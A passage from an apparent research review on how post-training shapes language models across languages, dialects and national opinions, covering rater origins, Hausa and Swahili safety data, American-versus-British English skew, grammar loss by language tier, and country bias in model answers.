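| Code | 21.9% | 25.3% | India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | 19.9% | 5.6% (fourth largest) | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

A rater's country probably makes little difference when judging whether a program runs, but it could matter a good deal in the general part, where prompts about marriage or children would go. In that part, 85% of the raters lived in three English-speaking countries. Nigerians made up 0.6% of the multilingual raters, and there were none in the other parts. The 13 languages include none from Africa or South Asia, so no Nigerian rated an answer in Hausa.

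Wang and colleagues took the multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had volunteered up to April 2023, and kept the languages roughly in proportion to their presence there. Chinese accounts for 30% of the prompts. Usage therefore influenced which languages got ratings. People who had given up on ChatGPT in their own language by early 2023 left few conversations, so they had little influence on a dataset that appeared two years later. Their absence from the data does not show that poor answers kept them away, since lack of internet access or interest would have had the same effect.

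Three to five people judged each pair of answers, and Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed best. If even those were far apart, they dropped the comparison. This makes sense for arithmetic, where the outlier is probably wrong. But suppose that, on the question about children, four raters in Ohio and London prefer a reply that calls parenthood a private decision, and one in Manila prefers a reply that calls it a duty. The procedure would discard the judgment from Manila. The dataset would then look more reliable, but it would contain less of the disagreement that could show a developer that people in different places want different answers.

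The figures give the share of raters in each country rather than the share of ratings, and one rater may have done a hundred times as many ratings as another. They are also based on where raters live, which may differ from their nationality. Some other projects, including the Community Alignment dataset and a few state-run collections, deliberately recruit raters by country.

There is less evidence about the companies with the most popular assistants. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, directly or through contractors, to rate and write answers. They cite a job board and two contractors' websites, which show that the hiring happens but not where the raters live. OpenAI's statement that most of GPT-4's alignment data was in English dates from 2023 and covers only the language of the data, not the people who produced it.

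### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

Part of post-training teaches a model what to refuse and how to answer someone in distress. Developers need examples to teach this and tests to check the result. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 safety datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent low-, medium- and high-resource languages.

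Auditors found less coverage when they looked at a single language. A collection described as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples might have only a few hundred prompts in a low-resource language, all machine-translated and checked by one person. Some text described as native writing was translated from English. Rater agreement figures were missing most often for the language with the fewest resources, sometimes for a good reason, such as sparing raters long exposure to abusive content. Several datasets presented as separate used the same raw text with new labels.

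Hausa had hate-speech data that native speakers reviewed, largely thanks to African research groups, but neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content. Scarcity of text does not fully explain this gap, since Swahili has noticeably more resources than Hausa.

A 2026 project used the same steps to translate policy material into Swahili and Hausa and check the results. The Swahili comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold, but the Hausa fell below it. Translation is the cheapest way to make post-training data, so if this result is common, translated data could help Swahili catch up with French while Hausa falls further behind both.

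One project is limited evidence, though, and with only one language in each tier, the effect of resources can't be separated from other differences between Hausa and Swahili. The tiers are also disputable, because Swahili makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl and some researchers classify languages below that share as low-resource. Despite the word "training" in the paper's title, many of the 20 datasets are tests or collections of labelled hate speech. Developers could have used these datasets, but the list isn't evidence that they did.

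### American and British English in both stages

None of these audits compares pretraining data with post-training data on the same measure. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) makes this comparison, but only for American and British English. English is the best-resourced language, so a shortage of English text cannot explain this regional gap. The gap also matters in Nigeria, where schools, courts and newspapers inherited British conventions.

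Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of words. In 1,538 of them the two forms differ in spelling, like *color* and *colour*, and in 275 they are different words, like *flashlight* and *torch*. For each pair they calculated

American share = American occurrences / (American + British occurrences)

They did this for six pretraining corpora and 21 public post-training datasets, and American forms were ahead in all 27.

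The post-training datasets contain 28.9 million occurrences of these words, of which 76.17% are American. The share is 80.94% in preference, reward and safety data, and 86.86% in the category that Nayeem and Rafiei call safety preference. These figures don't establish that the skew grows as training goes on, because the last one comes from a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and none of them has a counterpart in pretraining. For the pretraining corpora, Nayeem and Rafiei report the American share for each pair of words and then aggregate over the pairs.

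Pooling all occurrences can give quite a different answer from averaging over pairs. Suppose a text has only two pairs, one occurring 1,000 times, 700 of them American, and the other occurring 10 times, always American. Pooling gives 710 out of 1,010, or 70%, because nearly all the occurrences come from the common pair. Averaging the two shares, 70% and 100%, gives 85%, because the rare pair then has the same weight as the common one.

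Nayeem and Rafiei also give pair averages for each post-training dataset, allowing a comparison on the same scale. The two columns of averages in the table below weight every corpus or dataset equally, regardless of size.

| Data | American spelling, average over pairs | American vocabulary, average over pairs | All occurrences pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pretraining corpora | 77.6% | 67.6% | Not reported |
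| 12 fine-tuning datasets | 87.1% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| 9 preference, reward and safety datasets | 90.5% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| All 21 post-training datasets | 88.6% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

On the comparable measure, the American share is higher in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, by 11 percentage points for spelling and 9 for vocabulary. Comparing the pretraining average for spelling (77.6%) with the pooled post-training figure (76.2%) would make the skew appear to have shrunk slightly.

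The increase in the American share from fine-tuning data to preference data is much less certain. Three large collections of tasks, OpenOrca, Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN, supply 60% of the occurrences in the 21 datasets and have some of the lowest American shares. Without them, the pooled American share for fine-tuning data rises from 75% to about 84%, which is higher than the share for preference data. In the pair averages, preference data still has the higher American share, but only by about 3 points.

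The evidence for the larger step, from pretraining to post-training, has its own weaknesses. A small dataset contains only some of the 1,813 pairs, so the averages may cover different words. Computer code could also raise the American share, because programming languages use American spellings such as *color* even when the programmer is British. Some British words have other meanings that distort the count. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped *mail* and *post* from one dataset because *post* there usually meant a post on a website. Most of these problems affect both stages to some extent, and they probably don't explain the whole difference, but the 11-point figure is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

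Synthetic text could contribute to the increase, because a model that favors American forms will also use them in the text it generates. If it were the main reason, synthetic datasets should have more American spelling than human-written ones. OpenHermes 2.5, which is synthetic, has an American spelling average of 85.8%, while No Robots, which people wrote, has 90.2%. Two datasets cannot settle the question, but these do not suggest that synthetic text is the main reason.

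Nayeem and Rafiei also tested the base and post-trained versions of five model families. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the American or British form, kept the pairs that a model's tokenizer cut into equal numbers of tokens, and measured how improbable each sentence was under each model. All ten models assigned lower probability to the British sentences on average, and the difference was larger after post-training in all five families. If post-training were equally likely to widen or narrow the difference, it would widen it in all five families about once in 32 times.

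That fits the idea that post-training strengthens an American default, but post-training may simply strengthen all of a model's preferences. Suppose a base model gives *color* twice the probability of *colour*. If post-training squares all such ratios, *color* becomes four times as likely as *colour*, and the measured gap doubles even if the model has seen no new American words. Nayeem and Rafiei say that establishing a cause would take a controlled experiment. A first step could be to check whether the gap between American and British forms grows more than the gap between other pairs of near-equivalents.

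The preference for American English appears in what assistants write. Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, questions that contained none of the listed words. They classified the answers by comparing short word sequences with American and British books. On encyclopedic questions, 79% of GPT-4o's answers counted as American, and 45% still did when the prompt asked for British English. The classifier mislabels roughly one British news passage in ten, so error alone is unlikely to explain the 45%. The test did not compare models before and after post-training, so it does not show which stage produced the preference.

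Spelling is only distantly related to norms. A model can write *colour* throughout and still treat parenthood as most Americans do, and a Nigerian reader may not mind *color* at all. American and British spellings are useful as a marker of origin that a program can count in billions of words. If text with American spelling also tends to carry American assumptions, the extra 11 points would be a small reason for concern about norms as well, but Nayeem and Rafiei did not measure that.

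### Private data and actual behaviour

The leading laboratories do not publish most of their post-training data. Open projects such as Tülu do release theirs, so anyone can check which languages the data includes, but a large company's data may differ. Longpre and colleagues concede that private datasets may fill the gaps in public ones. These audits would not show, for example, whether Google or OpenAI had bought ratings in Hausa.

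Even complete access to the training data would not settle how it affects a model's behaviour. Some learning carries over between languages, so a dataset with no Hausa could improve a model's Hausa answers. The number of examples is also a poor guide to their influence, because a few hundred careful ones may have more effect than thousands of bad translations. And American raters can shift a model's answers towards American views only on questions where Americans judge differently from other people.

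The effect also depends on the base model's existing spelling habits. Suppose the examples for supervised fine-tuning use American spelling 80% of the time. A base model that already uses it 90% of the time would probably shift slightly toward British spelling, and one that uses it 70% of the time would shift toward American spelling. The same dataset could therefore narrow the gap in one model and widen it in another.

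## Language ability before and after post-training

Testing a model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence than counting its training examples. Researchers give the same test to a base model and to the assistant built from it, then compare the two scores in each language. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference comes from post-training or from the test affecting the two versions differently. This comparison requires a published base model, so the evidence comes from model families such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen rather than the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

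### Grammar in 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, by Zhanyu Chen and Jaap Jumelet of the University of Groningen, compares language ability before and after post-training in six model families. It uses pairs of sentences from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025). Software creates each pair by taking a sentence from text that linguists have annotated and replacing a verb with a form that doesn't agree with its subject. For example, "Many details remain to be worked out" becomes "Many details remains to be worked out". The software makes this change only where the language requires agreement. In Turkish, for instance, a plural subject often takes a singular verb, so the altered sentence could also be correct.

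A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The model doesn't have to answer a question, so a base model can't fail merely for not following instructions.

Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl. The percentages below are average accuracies for the largest model they tested in each family, with every language counting equally.

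| Tier | Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super high | More than 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| High | 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Turkish, Urdu | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Mid | 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Welsh, Amharic | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Low or zero | 10 million or fewer | 36 | Wolof, Gothic | 65.3% | 62.5% |

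Post-training lowered average accuracy in every tier of every family. Hausa is not among the 101 languages. About ten languages in the lowest tier, including Gothic and Hittite, no longer have native speakers, so that tier is an imperfect guide to how well models serve living communities.

A loss of three points means more in a language where the model was barely better than guessing. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the loss by the accuracy that the base model had above 50%:

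normalised loss = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 0.5)

After post-training, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3's score in English fell from 99.2% to 96.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 3.0 of its 49.2 points above guessing, or 6%. In Wolof, a language of Senegal, its score fell from 84.5% to 78.0%, a loss of 6.5 of its 34.5 points above guessing, or 19%.

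Across the tiers, from best to worst resourced, this model's normalised loss was 7.1%, 9.3%, 16.1% and 20.6%. The last figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 12.8% to 28.1%, partly because some of the languages have very few test sentences. It stayed between 17% and 21% when Chen and Jumelet removed the smallest test sets one at a time. They had already excluded 12 languages in which a Gemma 3 base model did no better than guessing, because the formula makes no sense there.

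Larger models lost less, especially in the top tier. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, lost 23.4% in the top tier and 35.9% in the lowest. The 27-billion-parameter model's loss was about 70% smaller in the top tier but only about 43% smaller in the lowest.

### The same losses on different scales

Whether these results show a widening gap depends on the scale. Here is the gap between the highest and lowest tiers, calculated from the averages for all six families.

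| Scale | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points, top minus lowest | 32.5 | 32.0 | Slightly narrower |
| Ratio of accuracy above guessing, top to lowest | 3.1 | 3.6 | Wider |
| Ratio of error rates, lowest to top | 16.1 | 6.8 | Narrower |

The top tier lost 3.3 points and the lowest tier 2.8, so the difference between them shrank by about half a point. But the lowest tier lost 18% of its accuracy above guessing, compared with 7% for the top tier. The ratio of the lowest tier's error rate to the top tier's still fell, because the top tier had so few errors to begin with. Its error rate more than doubled, from 2.1% to 5.5%, while the lowest tier's rose from 34.7% to 37.5%.

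Post-training hardly changed the difference in points between the top and lowest tiers, which shows how many more wrong choices a model makes in the lowest tier. The share lost is a better measure of how much of what a base model had learned survives post-training, and languages with little text lost a larger share.

The slight narrowing in points also depends on one family. The shares in this table use tier averages over all languages, including those where the base model scored no better than chance.

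| Model | Points lost, top tier | Points lost, lowest tier | Share lost, top tier | Share lost, lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.1 | 7.5 | 14% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.8 | 1.5 | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2% | 4% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 4.4 | 0.3 | 9% | 2% |

Cohere Labs designed TinyAya for many languages, especially those with little text. It lost 4.4 points in the top tier and almost nothing in the lowest. Without TinyAya, the average gap in points would have widened by only about 0.15. In the other five families, the lowest tier lost at least twice as large a share of its accuracy above guessing as the top tier did.

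Gemma 3's 30% in this table is higher than the 20.6% above because the published figure averages the losses of individual languages and leaves out the 12 where a base model scored near chance. The lowest tier has the larger loss either way, but the exact size of that loss is not very reliable.

The loss varied more between model families than between language tiers. Averaged over all languages where the base model beat guessing, the normalised loss was 1.4% for TinyAya and 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B. The base models had fairly similar accuracies, from 77% to 86%, which do not explain a twentyfold difference. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models, but none of them has disclosed enough to identify the cause. TinyAya's result shows that a heavier loss in low-resource languages is not inevitable.

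### Losses at equal confidence

Chen and Jumelet also compared results on individual pairs of sentences before and after post-training. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 31B were both right on 78.2% of the pairs and both wrong on 4.5%. Only the base model was right on 14.5%, and only the post-trained model was right on 2.9%. One of the pairs that only the base model got right was the sentence about details, for which the post-trained model preferred *remains*.

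The base model had usually preferred the correct sentence less strongly in the pairs that Gemma 4 lost than in those it kept. It had typically given the correct sentence about 150 times the probability of the wrong one in the lost pairs, compared with about 3,000 times in the kept pairs. Base models often have weaker preferences in low-resource languages, which could by itself explain why losses are greater in those languages.

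To check this, Chen and Jumelet compared pairs on which the base model was equally confident. They also controlled for the type of agreement, the distance between subject and verb, and any distracting nouns between them. The odds of losing a pair were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the top one, depending on the family. If a pair in the top tier had an 8% chance of being lost, a comparable pair in the lowest tier would have about a 17% to 27% chance.

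This is the best evidence in the study that post-training harms low-resource languages more, because it doesn't depend on how one scales the averages. However, confidence may be a weaker sign of knowledge in those languages. Gemma 3's base model strongly preferred the wrong sentence in at least a tenth of the pairs in the lowest tier, which almost never happened in the top tier. Some of its confident correct choices in the lowest tier were therefore probably luck, and post-training can reverse lucky choices more easily. The odds also count only losses. TinyAya had higher odds of losing a pair in the lowest tier too, but its overall accuracy there barely fell, presumably because it gained nearly as many pairs as it lost.

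### Sentence probabilities and direct answers

The comparison may understate the language ability of post-trained models. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text, but for post-trained models they placed each sentence inside the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. Post-trained models are trained to give helpful replies, and an isolated sentence from a newspaper or a Gothic Bible is an odd reply. Jumelet and colleagues had earlier tried several templates with Gemma 3 without improving its scores, so one badly chosen template is an unlikely explanation, but using any template could still affect the scores.

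In their own test of 42 models, accuracy was also lower after post-training, by 3.3 points on average once they controlled for model family and size. They grouped languages differently, comparing the most common tenth with the least common 60%. The gap between these groups grew from 19.7 to 21.3 points in Gemma 3 27B and from 18.1 to 19.4 in OLMo 2 32B, but stayed at about 17 in Llama 3 70B.

Chen and Jumelet also asked the model in English which of the two sentences was correct. With this method the overall loss almost disappeared, with average accuracy going from 70.1% to 69.6%. Gemma 4 lost only 2.1 points, compared with 9.5 when they used sentence probabilities. Much of its 30.9% loss may therefore be a change in how it rates isolated sentences rather than forgotten grammar.

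On this question, the accuracy gap between the top and lowest tiers grew from about 26 points to 29 after post-training, and it widened in five of the six families. Accuracy rose from about 84% to 85% in the top tier and fell from about 58% to 56% in the lowest. Llama 3 contributed most to the wider gap, since its accuracy rose from 62% to 72% in the top tier and barely changed in the lowest. Chen and Jumelet don't make this comparison themselves, but it can be calculated from their published figures.

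A likely reason is that post-training taught Llama 3 to answer questions, which helped only in languages whose grammar it had already learned. In the lowest tier, its base model scored 51% on the question and had learned little grammar to draw on. If so, post-training mostly exposed a gap that already existed. The wider gap still matters to users, because they see only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

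These results all concern agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, a small part of grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) also tests words like the English *any* and *ever*, which fit in some sentences ("I haven't seen any") but not others ("I have seen any"). On 47 Icelandic pairs, six models averaged 66.7%, compared with 86.4% on Icelandic agreement. The gap between the two scores was much smaller in some other languages. A model that handles agreement well may still write poorly, so the losses in agreement don't show a loss of overall fluency.

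### English dialects

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested whether post-training affects dialects, languages and opinions unequally. Its main models were 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. These are now obsolete, but the paper included versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference tuning, so it can show which stage made the difference.

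The dialect test used transcripts of a game that Americans, Indians and Nigerians played in English. One player gives hints about a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to supply the word.

The Mistral base model's accuracy was about 8% in American, Nigerian and Indian English, with only about one point between the dialects. Supervised fine-tuning into an assistant called OpenChat raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English. Another fine-tuned version of Mistral gained 29.3, 20.3 and 15.2 points, in the same order. Preference tuning then had a much smaller effect. The largest gap between dialects after post-training was 17.1 points.

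The model improved for all three groups of speakers, but the gap between them grew. Because the groups started at about the same level, the gap grew whether measured in points, as a ratio of scores or as a ratio of error rates. For a Nigerian using OpenChat in English, the score would have risen by almost 28 points but ended about 8 points further behind the score for an American.

Post-training therefore widened the measured gap, but it is less clear whether it created a difference in ability or revealed one. The base model failed 92% of the time, so its scores could differ little between dialects. The prompt explained the game but gave no solved example, so the base model may have failed mainly because it didn't understand the task. It could already have understood American players better without this being visible in the scores.

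Evidence from Basque makes this plausible. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports an average quality score of 2.98 for a Basque base model that received only the user's request. The same model scored 3.99 with a few example answers in the prompt, and the post-trained version scored 4.57. Almost two thirds of the improvement therefore required no further training. If the dialect test is similar, much of the gap was probably there before post-training, but confirming that would require testing the base model with solved examples.

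The results also call for caution because the three groups played separate games, so the American transcripts may have contained easier words or clearer hints. Output format also had a large effect. With a limit of ten tokens, the assistant version of Qwen 1.5 did worse than its base model because it began with an explanation and ran out of tokens before answering. With a limit of 100 tokens, it improved and did best on American English.

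Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, improved most in Indian English, gaining 7.4 points, compared with 4.0 in American English and 2.4 in Nigerian English. The American lead in the other models may be partly due to their particular training data, though Yi improved least in Nigerian English.

### Question answering and the languages in the data

Ryan and colleagues also tested the models in nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. They used Belebele, which has multiple-choice questions about short passages, and TyDiQA, which requires the model to copy the answer to a question out of a passage. For TyDiQA, they gave the models one solved example.

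Belebele scores rose in most languages and didn't fall significantly in any. On TyDiQA, Tülu 2, an open model built on Llama 2, improved in six of the nine languages, while Zephyr, built on Mistral, got significantly worse in six. All four assistants got worse in Bengali, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu 2 and 0.8% for Starling.

Ryan and colleagues attributed the difference to the languages in the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of its fine-tuning data was in other languages.

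| Language | Examples in Tülu's data | Share of Tülu's data | Examples in Zephyr's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,146,844 | 86.9% | 1,458,969 |
| Spanish | 33,091 | 2.5% | 876 |
| French | 30,977 | 2.3% | 359 |
| Korean | 23,293 | 1.8% | 4 |
| Russian | 9,137 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Indonesian | 3,761 | 0.3% | 3 |
| Bengali | 71 | 0.005% | 0 |

More than four fifths of Tülu's non-English examples came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied NVIDIA's multilingual prompts. The languages people used with ChatGPT therefore influenced Tülu's language mix as well.

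The explanation fits Tülu and Zephyr well, and later experiments support the general idea. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) found in 220 fine-tuning runs that adding languages generally helped, particularly in low-resource languages. But the language mix can't fully explain Tülu's results. Tülu had only those 71 examples in Bengali, yet it improved on Belebele in all nine languages, including Bengali, even though it got worse at the other Bengali task.

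The format of the two tests may be part of the reason. Belebele requires only a letter from A to D, and a model could learn to answer that way from English examples. The other test requires copying the right words out of a Bengali passage, which depends more on the model's ability in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues could not test this explanation because they compared finished models that differed in many ways besides their language mix.

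On Belebele, Tülu's largest gain was in English, so English speakers pulled further ahead in points.

### Knowledge questions in newer tests

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) states in its introduction that English-focused post-training has widened the performance gap between languages. Its own experiments concern how to build a Basque assistant. Further training in Basque worked better when it started from an English-centred assistant than from a base model. This suggests that at least some of what a model learns in English post-training is useful in Basque, even if English benefits more.

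Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three base models on each of three public datasets and tested them on Global-MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 42 languages. They determined each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options. The ranges below cover the three fine-tuning datasets.

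| Model | All languages, before | All languages, after | Amharic, before | Amharic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 35.9% to 37.2% | 26.8% | 27.8% to 28.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 34.8% to 39.1% | 25.6% | 24.9% to 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 43.9% to 44.0% | 29.2% | 29.7% to 30.5% |

Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia, fell 2 to 3 points further behind the average in Gemma 2. In Mistral, the gap grew by 1.3 points with one dataset and hardly changed with the other two. In Llama 3.1, it changed by no more than half a point. Fine-tuning therefore clearly widened the gap in only one of the three models. However, all the Amharic scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give, so they could easily fail to reflect a change in the models' knowledge. The models are also small and were only fine-tuned, while commercial assistants go through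 much more post-training.

Huang and colleagues found a larger change in confidence. In Yoruba, which was not in the fine-tuning data, accuracy stayed the same while the models assigned higher probabilities to their answers. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In Gemma 2, it rose from 0.07 to between 0.14 and 0.19 in Amharic, and from 0.05 to between 0.19 and 0.32 on average across languages.

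Overconfidence was therefore no worse in Amharic than in other languages, at least in that model. But answers in English often became more accurate as well as more confident, while answers in Yoruba only became more confident. If the assistant's wording reflects the higher probabilities it gives its answers, Yoruba speakers would find its mistakes harder to spot than before.

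## Opinions and norms before and after post-training

Researchers have also tested base models and assistants on norms, comparing their answers with people's or with each other's. The published results differ on the direction of the change, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Agreement with seven countries

Ryan and colleagues made one of the earliest comparisons, using the same Llama 2 and Mistral models as in their dialect test. They took questions from GlobalOpinionsQA, which has 2,556 questions from international surveys on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. Pollsters had asked most of the questions in only a few countries, so Ryan and colleagues chose the country with the most answers in each of seven regions: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They kept the 245 questions that people in all seven countries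 had answered.

For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer option with the share of people who chose it. Their agreement score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The table shows Llama 2's agreement with Americans minus its agreement with people in each other country, in percentage points.

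| Country | Base model | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other models showed similar trends. Every base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and every post-trained model agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans. The split was therefore between the United States, Germany and Australia and a second group of Jordan, China and Nigeria. Because the scores are differences, they don't show whether agreement with Nigerians fell or only rose less than agreement with Americans.

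Part of the shift may also come from post-training making a model more certain of answers it already preferred, which can bring it closer to countries where most people give those answers. Suppose that 50% of people in one country answer yes to a question and 80% do in another. A base model that gives yes a probability of 55% is 5 points from the first country and 25 from the second. If post-training raises that probability to 90%, the model is 40 points from the first country and 10 from the second, even though its preferred answer hasn't changed.

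A model can match a country's answers closely just because both are spread similarly over the options. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked a post-trained OLMo model what percentage of people would choose each option on World Values Survey questions, without naming a country. The model's percentages matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, though it had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options. The probabilities that models give to the answer letters, which Ryan and colleagues used, are instead too uneven. On a measure of how evenly answers are spread, people averaged 0.77 and three post-trained models scored between 0.17 and 0.51.

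A base model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers would agree best with whichever country is most divided. If Nigerians were more divided than Americans on the 245 questions in the 2024 comparison, that could be why all the base models started out closer to Nigerians. Greater certainty can't fully explain the shift towards Americans, because it brings a model closer to a country only when the model favours the answer that most people there give. The shift probably reflects some change in which answers the models favour, but its size is hard to interpret.

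### A reward model's ranking of countries

Ryan and colleagues also examined opinions about countries, using the reward model behind Starling, one of the Mistral-based assistants. They collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag and which one people never want to visit. They answered each question with each of 181 countries and ranked the countries by the reward model's score, reversing the ranking for unflattering questions. They then averaged each country's ranks.

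The reward model's ranking closely matched Gallup polls in which about a thousand American adults rated 21 countries. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll. The reward model and the Americans both ranked Britain, Canada, Japan and France in the top four and North Korea last.

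Several facts weaken this as evidence of American influence. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for Starling, so any influence from American raters was indirect. The comparison included only American polls, and people in many other countries would probably also rank Canada above North Korea. Among all 181 countries, Morocco, the United States, Slovenia and New Zealand scored highest, and those results don't clearly reflect American opinion.

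Starling, the assistant trained with this reward model, did not reproduce its ranking of countries. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again by the probability each language model assigned to the same answers. Starling's ranking was close to those of the Mistral base model and other models built on it, but correlated poorly with its reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning had little effect here because its prompts did not include questions of this kind. If so, it matters which questions developers include as well as who rates the answers. For example, the mostly American and British raters of NVIDIA's general comparisons might have little effect on what a model says about marriage if few of the prompts concern family life.

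### Taking sides between countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether models take sides in disputes between countries. In one story, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent used 28 pairs drawn from China, Japan, Indonesia, the United States, Canada, Venezuela, France and Australia. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that a habit of picking the first answer would cancel out. From 79 stories, they kept the 31 in which reversing the question usually reversed the answer.

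They report the results in log-odds. For a dispute between China and another country, this is

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 means no preference, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A score of +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in China's favour, and −3 means the reverse. These are the scores for the four Chinese model families when prompted in English.

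| Model | Developer | Base model | Post-trained model | Odds for China afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.5 to 1 |

Three of the four Chinese families moved towards China, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. The three Western families, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral, all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04 points. Six of the seven families therefore moved in the direction Bladon and Bent consider the maker's.

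If each family were equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives p = 0.032. But two of the six families that shifted the same way have doubtful baselines. GLM's published base model behaved unlike the other families' base models, possibly because its training already included instructions and answers. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score depends on a tiny part of what it might have written. Without these two families, the count is four out of five, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance three times in eight.

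An assistant can also move in its maker's direction without favouring the maker's own country. Mistral is French, but its assistant scored −1.46 on France with English prompts and +0.45 with French prompts. The Western assistants were least negative about China when the other country was the United States. Their shift is better described as a move against China than as a move in favour of their home countries.

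The evidence that post-training changed Qwen is much stronger than the evidence for a general rule. Qwen's base model showed no preference for China, even though Alibaba had trained it largely on Chinese text. It gave 99.8% of its probability to the permitted answers, so the lack of preference wasn't due to a failure to give a valid answer. The assistant's preference extended even to invented countries. It favoured Zhaodong most and Bretherland least, so it was responding at least partly to how the names sounded. An instruction to answer neutrally reduced its score on which country was more justified from +3.09 to +1.37, but didn't eliminate the preference.

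Bladon and Bent accept that base models may hold preferences that this test can't detect. As with the dialect scores, post-training might only have revealed them. Qwen's result is some evidence that post-training created the preferences, but one model family can't settle the question for the others.

The answer format greatly affected the measured bias, even among assistants. GLM almost always begins its reply with a new line, and Yi often begins with a bracket, so a test that reads only the first token misses their choices. Before Bladon and Bent corrected for this, Yi appeared to have moved towards China. When they let the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen chose China hardly more often than China's opponents, and Qwen's score at the moment of choosing fell to +0.84. Gemma's preference against China grew from −1.01 to −4.65. A user who asks for an explanation may therefore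 see a very different bias from the one in the headline figures.

Qwen's preference for China also varied by language, scoring +2.91 in English, +1.92 in Chinese and about +0.9 in French. The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. None of the eight countries is African. If post-training does tend to favour the developer's part of the world, Nigerians could be at a disadvantage however much text exists in their languages, because few of the companies that train such models are in Africa.

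### The range of opinion within a country

A model can match a country's average opinion while giving everyone there the same views. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this by asking models to predict how real respondents answered the World Values Survey. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, including age, country, religion and how traditional and trusting the person was. The test covered 10,000 answers to six questions in 12 countries, with all the prompts in English.

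Ziaei calculated the spread of the predictions as a share of the human spread:

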